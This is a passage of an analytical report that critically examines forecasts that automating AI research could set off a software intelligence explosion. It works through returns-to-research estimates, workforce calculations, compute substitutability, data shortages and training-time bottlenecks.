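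According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 also fails at some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced human researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging has a checkable answer and is close to the ordinary coding that AI does best, so these failures are evidence against the idea that AI has mastered execution and lacks only judgement. Chan and colleagues also cite Whitfill and colleagues, who found in March that many code changes that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test, would not be good enough for the real project.

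Newer models have not closed the gap either. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of general capability. Epoch AI's staff analyse AI rather than build it, so this is only indirect evidence about work at OpenAI or Anthropic. But it suggests that models with high benchmark scores still cannot do a large part of an office researcher's job.

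### Four things that automation can mean

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objects that discussions of this subject conflate four things: delegating tasks to AI, automating tasks, automating the whole process, and speeding up progress.

A researcher who delegates a task to an AI agent remains responsible for it and may have to explain it twice, correct the agent along the way and throw away half of the result. The task is automated only when the researcher no longer has to do any of this. To automate the whole research process, AI would also have to handle everything between tasks, such as noticing that a result is suspiciously good and dropping the next three experiments because of it. Even full automation would speed up progress only if nothing else, such as a shortage of chips, held it back.

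Most of the company figures measure delegation. OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays show how much work people hand over, and its intervention rate shows how often they have to take some of it back. Anthropic's 26% comes closer to measuring the automation of tasks, though a person still supervises. The only figure on the automation of the process is the 0% at level 5, which rates tasks separately. A company could in principle reach 100% on every task in the index and still need people to decide how the tasks fit together.

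Narayanan's precedent is software engineering, where AI now writes much of the code but has not taken over the engineer's job. Anthropic's experience fits this well. When Claude began to produce more code, human review became the new bottleneck, and staff had far more ideas and tools than they could pursue. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

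Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, gives a reason to take that caveat seriously. If engineers must still do the rest of their job for each piece of code, faster coding can raise their output only so much. An engineer who used to spend half the day coding and half on other necessary work could at most double their output, even if coding became instant. An eightfold rise therefore means that either AI also sped up the other work or engineers are now merging a good deal of code that they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing.

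Favaro and Clark anticipated much of this objection in June, in a passage headed "What if we're wrong?", and their reply is probably the best one. They argue that AI rarely advances through flashes of insight. Ideas on the scale of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, which they say Claude already does well. So even if AI never learns to choose problems well, a few people who do could direct far more research than before. They add that AI may eventually acquire this judgement too, as it acquired the ability to explain why a joke is funny.

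The reply is strong against anyone who thinks that AI must automate the whole process before it matters. Chan and colleagues' argument doesn't require full automation either, because their feedback loop gets stronger as the human share of the work falls. But the software precedent counts against their timetable. AI went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to more than 80% in about 16 months, and people were still doing the reviewing and choosing at the end. Chan and colleagues' forecast that AI will take over most AI research within a few years assumes that it will take over these jobs too. The evidence for that is a trend in well-specified tasks and a test in which Claude lost four times out of five to researchers who were performing well.

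The two sides disagree less about the present than about what comes next. Chan and colleagues cite a February 2026 paper on reliability, which Narayanan helped to write, on the weaknesses of current AI agents. Both sides could also accept the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR examined internal data and interviewed staff between August and October. According to Globaia's summary, METR concluded that AI was speeding up the work mainly by helping researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers did describe "signs of life". Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

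## How could AI research by AI speed itself up?

In the feedback loop, AI systems add to a company's research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better AI systems. Chan and colleagues calculate that this could make progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. The result depends mostly on how quickly improvements in software get harder to find. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1. Published estimates fall on both sides of 1.

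### The loop

Chan and colleagues argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were ten times fewer researchers or if they worked ten times more slowly. More researchers should therefore speed it up, although this doesn't necessarily follow, since the extra researchers may repeat each other's work or have to wait for the same results.

The second step is easiest to see with running costs. If a new algorithm halves the number of chips that one artificial researcher needs, a company can run twice as many on the chips it already has. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of a given level of language model performance has been falling 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. At those rates, an automated workforce would grow 100-fold in roughly eight months to two years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. Part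 of the fall in price came from cheaper hardware, so software alone would take longer.

Engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and this was the first feedback loop that worried people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* retells a calculation that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over all the work needed to sustain that pace. Faster chips would make the AI researchers faster, so each doubling would take half as long as the one before, and computing speed would become infinite after four years. But AI has never supplied all that labour. Each generation of chips has also needed more people and capital than the last, and there are limits to how quickly a factory can start producing a new generation.

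Chan and colleagues concentrate on software mainly because it can be improved without waiting for a factory. Eth and Davidson gave another reason in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), 18 months before they joined the 22 authors. Most proposals for governing AI rely on tracking computing hardware, so regulators could miss an explosion on chips a company already owned.

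### Twenty million researchers?

Chan and colleagues estimate a company's effective research workforce, meaning the number of human researchers whose output its AI systems could match, with a single division. OpenAI has enough chips for running models to generate roughly 10¹³ tokens (ten trillion) a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, AI systems wrote about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues count as one researcher's working day. This gives

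$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens per day}}{5\times 10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times 10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

or 20 million. They allow for the number of tokens in a researcher's day to be ten times higher or lower, so the range runs from 2 million to 200 million. Hence the phrase "at least millions" in the main text.

The method comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, which gave a lower number in October 2025. Epoch AI put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on estimates of its chips and ChatGPT's traffic. It estimated that GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do a working day's worth of software tasks. It combined this with a second estimate, based on how fast people think, to get 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already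 do.

The figure of 500,000 tokens is probably too low. It comes from a benchmark first released in 2024 and measures how much the AI systems wrote in the time they had, whether or not the result was as good as an expert's. Eth and Davidson noted in March 2025 that AI could beat experts at some research tasks with a two-hour limit, but people did better when both had more time. So those tokens probably produced less than an expert's day of work.

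OpenAI's figures on its researchers' use of agents allow a rough check, which Chan and colleagues don't make. Daily costs of $600 for the median researcher and $7,000 for the heaviest-using tenth imply an average of at least $940. At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, eight hours of agent work cost at least $300. By comparison, 500,000 tokens cost $5 at the $10 per million that Epoch AI assumed for GPT-5. Taken at face value, this sixtyfold difference would cut the workforce from 20 million to about 330,000, well below Chan and colleagues' range.

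This check probably overcorrects. API prices also cover the text that agents read, newer models may cost more per token, and a good agent may do more in eight hours than a person. Still, it suggests that agents doing real research use far more computing than those on the old benchmark did.

Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's systems. Such systems might cost far more at first, because developers can often get better results by letting a model think for longer. Eth and Davidson describe a case in which AI has to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of a few thousand people, which is roughly how many a frontier developer already has. They expect the cost to fall soon afterwards. However, at their estimate of six months per doubling of efficiency, the ten doublings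 needed to close a thousandfold gap would take five years, unless progress had already sped up.

The estimate also assumes that all the chips that run models are used for research. Many of those chips now serve customers, and Epoch AI estimates that ChatGPT accounts for four-fifths of OpenAI's tokens. A company that set aside a tenth of those chips for research would have 2 million artificial researchers instead of 20 million. It could run more by taking chips from training and experiments, which Epoch AI thought used more than half of OpenAI's compute. But the researchers would need those chips to test their ideas.

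Even with a tenth of the chips and the higher cost from OpenAI's figures, the workforce would be about 33,000, several times the size of a frontier developer's staff, which numbers in the thousands. It is therefore fairly safe to say that full automation would greatly enlarge the workforce, unless the first expert-level systems are extremely expensive to run. It is much less certain that the workforce would reach millions.

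### When progress accelerates

A larger workforce doesn't guarantee that progress will keep accelerating, because researchers use up the easy improvements first. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy model. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers.

If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers write them in a month and a half. If each doubling continues to take 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the doublings keep getting shorter, and in theory infinitely many of them fit into the first eight months. But if each takes three times as many, the first three doublings require 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress then slows even though the workforce is growing. If each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers, every doubling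 takes two months.

Chan and colleagues use a standard equation from the economics of innovation to describe the same contest:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *A* is the quality of the AI software, *t* is time, and *dA/dt* is how fast the quality improves. *E* is effective research labour, and the exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. Doubling *E* multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, so if λ is below 1, twice as many researchers make progress less than twice as fast, perhaps because some of them duplicate each other's work.

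The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. To see this, divide both sides by *A*, which gives the growth rate, the speed of improvement relative to the quality already reached:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

If the workforce stays the same size, each doubling of quality divides the growth rate by 2^β.

After full automation the workforce consists of AI systems, so it grows as the software improves. Chan and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the equation gives

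$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = k^{\lambda}A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

Each doubling of quality now has two effects. It doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, and it uses up ideas, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. The growth rate rises only if λ is greater than β. Chan and colleagues define *r* as λ/β, so this means *r* must be above 1. This version of the model leaves out limits on compute and data.

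Researchers can estimate *r* from past data, before AI has automated anything. If software quality and the number of researchers have both grown at steady rates, the extra researchers must have exactly offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. Then *r* equals the growth rate of quality divided by the growth rate of the number of researchers. For example, if quality doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice, *r* is 1.5.

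### The estimates of *r*

Chan and colleagues take their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published them through Epoch AI in 2025. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured quality by how quickly software had come to need less computing for a given level of performance, and labour by the number of people publishing papers in each field. Their central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9.

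These estimates are very uncertain. The 90% interval is 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision and 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning, so in both fields the data are compatible with progress that fades. Only the interval for language models, 1.07 to 3.21, is entirely above 1, and its lower end is only slightly so. The language model estimate is probably the most relevant of the three, since the systems now taking over research work are built on language models.

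Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compared these values with estimates from Eth and Davidson, a later study of computer vision by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and a 2024 study of computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues. Tadepalli also added a new estimate.

| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
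| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |

Chess is the only field with a central value below 1. It also has the best data on progress, because ratings record how strong the programs were at different times, while for the other fields Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of improvement over the whole period. But a chess program is a poor stand-in for a language model.

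The table contains less independent evidence than it appears to. Davidson co-wrote two of the estimates, Ho co-wrote both the chess study and the 2025 analysis, and several of the estimates use the same few measurements of efficiency.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) was also cautious. It concluded from the work of Erdil and colleagues that the returns might be high enough for growth to accelerate, but that the evidence was inconclusive and people should prepare for the possibility. It also cites a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20% chance of explosive growth two years after AI reached a roughly human level.

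### A year's progress in five weeks

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central values across the three fields. This gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so *r* is about 1.39. Because λ exceeds β by 0.39, each doubling of quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before.

They set the first doubling at 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double the efficiency of training. The growth rate is ten times as high after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add up the times:

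$$4.5 \times \frac{1-0.76^{9}}{1-0.76} \approx 17\ \text{months}$$

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

Swapping Chan and colleagues' two exponents gives the opposite case, which they don't calculate. With λ = 1.01 and β = 1.40, *r* is 0.72 and each doubling takes 31% longer than the last. The table compares the two cases with one in which λ and β are equal.

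| | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 | λ = β | λ = 1.01, β = 1.40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second doubling | 3.4 months | 4.5 months | 5.9 months |
| Third doubling | 2.6 months | 4.5 months | 7.7 months |
| Ninth doubling | 0.5 months | 4.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine | about 17 months | about 3½ years | about 12½ years |

The acceleration in Chan and colleagues' example comes late. Over the whole 17 months, the company would make a little more than three years' worth of progress at today's pace. The first few months would look much like the present, and the company would not reach the rate of a year's progress in five weeks until the end.

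Progress would continue even if *r* were below 1. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 but the first doubling after automation takes only a month, because the workforce has suddenly grown so large. Software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. They think this may be similar to the yearly improvement in today's best AI systems from software and hardware combined. Progress would then slow considerably.

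I would be more careful with the 17 months than with the general pattern.

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, although Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the things that slow research. Tadepalli and Ord both cap λ at 1. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data can't determine the two exponents separately, and hope that the ratio is more reliable. But how fast research accelerates depends on the difference between the exponents as well as their ratio. If λ is 1 and *r* stays at 1.39, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress reaches the tenfold pace after 23 months.

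The result is far more sensitive to *r*. With Tadepalli's central value of 1.07 and λ again at 1, progress still accelerates, but it would take more than seven years and about 50 doublings to become ten times as fast. Fifty doublings are a quadrillionfold improvement, which is hard to imagine on a fixed stock of chips. So if *r* is only slightly above 1, progress accelerates too slowly to compress years of progress into months.

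In that case, most of any speed-up would have to come from the sudden growth of the workforce when research is automated. Chan and colleagues' example leaves out this effect. It starts from today's doubling time, even though a far larger workforce has just replaced a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson guess that the larger workforce might cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two. If the first doubling in Chan and colleagues' example took one month, the 17 months would shrink to less than four.

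### Infinity at 19 months

If the doublings in the original example continue to shrink, their total length approaches a limit, which Chan and colleagues don't calculate:

$$\frac{4.5}{1-2^{-0.39}} \approx 19\ \text{months}$$

In the model, software quality becomes infinite at that point. Progress is ten times as fast as today after 17 months, a hundred times as fast less than two months later, and a thousand times as fast within another week. No real process can reach infinite quality, so the model must fail before month 19.

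Chan and colleagues accept that their model cannot hold indefinitely, because *r* must eventually drop below 1 as AI approaches computational and physical limits. They write that nobody knows how much progress is possible before then. The five-week figure requires software to become roughly 370 times better on the same chips while *r* stays the same.

Ord compares such infinities to those in physics, where they are a sign that some effect missing from the model must take over. A model can still describe much of the rise before that happens, just as exponential growth describes the early spread of many things that later level off. Ord identifies one missing effect: each round of the loop takes time, but the equation treats improvements as feeding back instantly. If a round has a minimum length, however short, quality can't become infinite by any particular date, though it can still grow faster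 than exponentially.

### What counts as better software?

The assumption that the workforce grows in proportion to software quality is exactly right only if "quality" means the efficiency of running a model, because doubling that efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers. But existing estimates of *r* for AI research mostly use the efficiency of training, which gives a company more capable researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers also rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call "potentially questionable".

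Tadepalli tried to measure the running efficiency directly, mainly from the fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. After removing the effect of better hardware, this gives a 3.2-fold improvement a year. Because that figure came from a small set of models over a short period, Tadepalli combined it with three estimates of training efficiency, which gave a rate of about 2.5-fold a year. Staff numbers at frontier developers grew almost as fast, at about 2.4-fold a year, which is why *r* comes out at 1.07.

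The second condition in Tadepalli's model is that AI takes over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Otherwise, people become the bottleneck, however efficient the artificial researchers are. In a simulation that varied all the inputs within their plausible ranges, efficiency improved fast enough in 56% of cases, automation spread fast enough in 85%, and both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and the possibility of AI with better research judgement than any human, which could make it more likely.

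Tadepalli and Chan both work at GovAI, and Tadepalli thanks Chan, Manning and Davidson for feedback. That someone so close to the warning's authors got a nearly even result is a good reason not to treat their central estimates as settled. The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for nearly half of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold.

### Growth in compute and in authors

Companies were adding chips very quickly during the years the estimates cover, so some of the progress that researchers credit to software may have come from those chips or depended on them. Chan and colleagues say this would make the estimates of *r* too high for a world with a fixed stock of chips.

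Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations. The researchers accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 over 11 years is roughly 9% a year. Dividing that rate by the growth in staff would put *r* at about 0.1.

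That is surely too pessimistic, because a company with a fixed stock of chips would still have a very large stock. Methods that help only at a large scale would still work there, and researchers might find more of them, but they would lose the extra benefit that such methods bring as training runs grow. Nobody has separated these two effects well enough to say how far the estimates should be lowered.

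Experiments pose a related problem. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that the usual condition on *r* is enough only if research labour can readily substitute for computing.

Counting authors is also a crude way to measure labour. An error in the number of researchers does not affect *r* if it stays the same proportion every year, because *r* depends on growth rates. But the estimate is biased when a field borrows ideas from neighbouring fields that are growing at a different rate. The Transformer, for example, uses a technique first developed for computer vision, so some vision researchers were in effect working on language models. The estimate of *r* is too low if the neighbouring fields grew more slowly than the field itself, because counting only the field's own authors then overstates the growth in labour, and too high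 if they grew faster.

### Reasons *r* could be higher

Most estimates cover only the initial, most expensive stage of training and leave out later improvements, such as further training on particular tasks and better tools for agents. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single improvements of this kind often helped as much in a particular area as a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold one.

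The model may also undervalue talent. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is implausible. If a few brilliant researchers can do what no crowd of average ones can, making AI systems smarter would increase effective labour by more than the equation allows. Ord regards models based on efficiency as something like a lower bound, because AI could also make itself more intelligent. But the same argument weakens the estimate of 20 million researchers, because if crowds can't replace talent, millions of copies of a system slightly below the best humans might add little.

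Trammell (2026), head of economics at Epoch AI, adds in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that artificial researchers wouldn't leave to start a competing company, and that developers could eventually make them more varied in their thinking than people are. Today they think much more alike than people do, which he considers a severe limitation. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

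### Can millions of researchers work at once?

Economists have tested the standard equation on economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. An automated workforce could grow by a factor of ten or more in a year, and the equation sets no upper limit on how much a sudden influx of researchers can speed up productivity growth. Trammell thinks this is its main flaw. No number of engineers joining a robot factory today could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, and some of those steps must wait for others.

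Trammell therefore adds a ceiling on how much research effort people or AI systems can usefully apply at one time. Better tools, such as software that coordinates a team of agents, raise the ceiling. Automation itself might raise it a great deal at first, since new copies of a model can start with everything the others know. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling rises. If it rises at least as fast as the workforce grows, the standard result holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation could make progress permanently faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

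An *r* below 1 would still rule out an explosion in Trammell's model, but an *r* above 1 would no longer be enough to produce one. Trammell still expects that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, and objects mainly to how confidently people use past growth rates to predict one and its date. Researchers have barely studied how fast the ceiling rises. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then test how much that size increases with better coordination tools.

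## Could computing power, data or time hold it back?

Computing power is probably the limit most likely to stop a software-driven intelligence explosion. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, millions of artificial researchers would soon be waiting for chips. The one attempt to estimate this limit from company data produces opposite results depending on whether experiments are assumed to need that growth. A shortage of data looks less serious for AI research than for fields such as biology. Tasks that only people can do matter less the faster automation advances. Training time would probably limit the speed of progress but still allow a large acceleration.

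### Experiments and chips

The usual calculation with *r* treats researchers as the only input. But a researcher with an idea for a better training method also needs chips to test it. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu ask how far extra thinking can replace experiments. More researchers could design each experiment more carefully and discard weak ideas sooner. Or every serious idea may need a large test, however many researchers have thought about it.

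Economists measure how easily compute can replace researchers with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of compute. If σ is 2, a company minimizing its costs will use four times as much compute per researcher. If σ is 1, it will use twice as much. If σ is 0, it will keep the ratio the same, like a taxi firm that needs one driver per car whatever drivers cost.

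The same number determines what happens when researchers become abundant and chips do not. In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort *F* depends on research compute *K* and research labour *L*:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

Here γ (gamma) is the weight of compute. The table shows how much research effort grows when the number of researchers rises but the stock of chips stays the same, with γ set to one half. For σ = 1, where the formula is undefined, the table uses its limit, $K^{\gamma}L^{1-\gamma}$.

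| σ | 100 times as many researchers | 10,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times the effort | 2,550 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit. An explosion could then happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, and in that case a human staff of constant size could cause one too. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies, and *r* must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, the threshold for *r* is higher. With equal weights, the threshold is 2, above Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of 1.89 for language models.

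To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected figures on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They first treated people and raw computing as the inputs. Computing had become far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had used much more of it per employee, so they estimated σ at 2.58.

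They then replaced raw computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. If a company doubles its research chips but its largest training run also doubles, it can run no more of these experiments than before. With this change, they estimated σ at −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

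The results differ so much because the same chip purchases can be explained in two ways. If small experiments are good enough, companies bought chips because chips were cheap, and they could have hired people instead. If experiments have to grow along with the largest runs, companies needed the extra chips to keep testing ideas at a relevant size, so the purchases don't show that people could have done the job.

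More efficient algorithms don't remove the bottleneck in the second case. Chan and colleagues point out that such algorithms help experiments and full training runs in the same proportion. Each experiment needs less computing power, but the frontier model it has to resemble becomes correspondingly more advanced.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took the ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could therefore be badly wrong. Using one ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the second equation, so wages and chip prices are left to explain only the number of staff.

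The first estimate is fragile in a different way. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar. That is generous when one check moves the estimate from above 1 to below it, although 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from 1.

Evidence on whether small experiments predict the results of large ones would be more useful. Chan and colleagues cite work on scaling laws, formulas that use the results of small models to predict how well much larger ones will perform. But they also note that the Transformer's gains are large when training uses a lot of compute and relatively small when it uses little, so a company that tested it only on small runs might have passed it over.

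In Whitfill and Wu's model, researchers may be able to learn what they need from experiments smaller than the largest run. If an experiment a thousandth the size is enough, the chips for one full-sized experiment can run a thousand small ones. Compute remains a bottleneck if that fraction stays fixed, because the number of experiments still can't grow. But if artificial researchers learned to manage with a ten-thousandth, and later a millionth, they could run more and more useful experiments on the same chips. The compute objection is therefore weakest if AI is good at designing small experiments. Chan and colleagues also mention algorithms that someone can work out without experiments, and research directions that rely less on compute.

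A company could free some chips by serving fewer customers. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, a sceptical essay from 2025, argued that leading companies were so short of compute that they were unlikely to let AI researchers freely use billions of dollars' worth of it. Most of their compute went to fairly predictable gains for the next model. The essay also suggested that companies would make serving customers a much lower priority if a little more research compute brought extremely rapid progress, so that shift would be a sign to look for.

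Companies could also buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models a loop in which higher output pays for more compute and data, which may relieve the bottlenecks. But factories and data centres take time to build, so this loop can't support an explosion that is supposed to happen on the chips a company already has.

### Data

AI models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples that experts wrote for them. Chan and colleagues cite a 2024 projection that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to sustain even today's rate of progress after 2028. Faster progress would presumably bring the shortage sooner. Experts may not be able to fill the gap, because they would struggle to write useful examples for a system that is better than they are at the task.

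For maths and coding, companies can already produce training data without anyone writing out solutions first. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do whatever led to the successful ones. The supply of this data depends on how many attempts the company's chips can run and how quickly the program can check them.

Biology is harder because testing is slow. Suppose testing a piece of code takes a minute and testing a change in living cells takes a week. A model learning to code can go through about 10,000 rounds of trial and correction before the first cell result arrives. That result will probably also be noisier and cost more.

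Much of AI research is closer to coding. An agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. Interconnects objected that this covers only the tidier part of the work, because researchers also explore the data, develop intuitions and risk large training runs on them. In work on the Tülu 3 language models, for example, a small set of artificial data meant to teach the models to follow instructions also improved their maths and reasoning. The essay calls this a lucky find, not something a system could reach by steadily improving a score.

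Thousands of agents trying different mixtures of data would probably find more good ones by luck than a human team would. But each try uses chips, so the data problem is partly a compute problem. The agents also need a way to measure whether a result is good. In Anthropic's experiment with agents on a safety problem, people supplied that measure.

The shortage may have less effect on whether an explosion happens than on what kind of AI it produces. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* raises the possibility that even unlimited computing power would leave AI weak in fields where no program can grade the answers. AI systems might then become vastly better at coding and maths, and perhaps at improving themselves, without surpassing people at everything else.

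### The last tenth of the work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of that work instantly. People still need ten days for the rest, so the project can go at most ten times as fast. If AI does its part only ten times as fast as people, the project takes 19 days, which is just over five times as fast.

If people still do 5% of the work, the maximum speedup is 20 times, and if they do 2.5%, it is 40 times. If every round of improvement halves the human share, the cap doubles each round, even though people never drop out entirely. The doubling would stop if some task could never be automated, but not if some tasks just took longer to automate than the rest, provided AI could do them soon enough.

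*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a whole economy. In the model, progress and automation in one area of research make research in other areas more productive, and higher economic output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two feedback loops together are stronger than diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere makes growth infinite within six years. The result holds even if some tasks resist automation, as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough.

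This supports the warning less than it may appear to. "Fast enough" is a condition of the model, and the paper's abstract doesn't claim that the world meets it. The model also lets hardware improve and the economy fund more research, whereas a software-driven explosion would have to run on roughly the chips that already exist. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that they lack data on which tasks will remain hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

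Tadepalli studies the case with a fixed stock of chips. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks and has unlimited computing for them, *L* human researchers can raise total research capacity to at most

$$\bar{R} = L(1-\alpha)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

In this formula, σ measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. If σ is 0, the tasks are needed in fixed proportions, and the formula gives the same tenfold cap as the simple arithmetic. Tadepalli uses 0.61, which raises the cap to about 370 times. The table applies the model to three levels of automation. Its last column assumes the AI systems can do 100 times as much work as the human staff.

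| Share of tasks AI can do | Cap if σ = 0 | Cap if σ = 0.61 | Research capacity if σ = 0.61, with 100 times the staff's labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times | 5.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 370 times | 68 times |
| 99% | 100 times | about 130,000 times | 101 times |

When AI can do half of the research tasks, the half left to people limits progress, and a larger AI workforce would barely help. When it can do 99% of them, people hardly limit progress, which then depends almost entirely on the size of the AI workforce. Automating further at that point only spreads the same computing power over more tasks, so Tadepalli's two conditions, on automation and on efficiency, must both hold.

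Tadepalli used METR's time horizons and the range of times that people need for different tasks to estimate how fast the cap is rising. The estimated return is 3.45, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort would double the cap about three and a half times. A return above 1 meets the condition on automation. The 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22, so the condition may not be met, but in 80% of the simulations the efficiency of running AI was the tighter constraint.

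That is fairly favorable to the case for an explosion, but the estimate rests on METR's well-specified software tasks and assumes that the tasks that are hard to automate are those that take people a long time. Choosing a research question may take only an afternoon and still be among the last things AI learns to do well.

The same kind of reasoning suggests that AI will speed up some sciences far more than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones treats the gain in any field as depending on the share of tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The paper's examples range from cancer treatment to software design.

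### Training runs of three months

Some steps take time no matter how many researchers and chips are available. Chan and colleagues think the most significant of these is the training run, which can take three months or more.

This is hard to reconcile with their own worked example, in which progress becomes ten times as fast within about 17 months. The last four doublings of software quality together take just over three months. Software would become 16 times better in about the time it takes to train one model today, so most of that gain would have to come from something other than training a new model from scratch.

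Chan and colleagues suggest two ways round the problem. Developers can keep improving the same model after its main training, for example by training it further on particular tasks. They can also make training more efficient, so that a model reaches a given level of ability sooner. An early example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent that by 2025 had found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%, according to Whitfill and Wu. It would take 69 cuts of that size to halve the training time.

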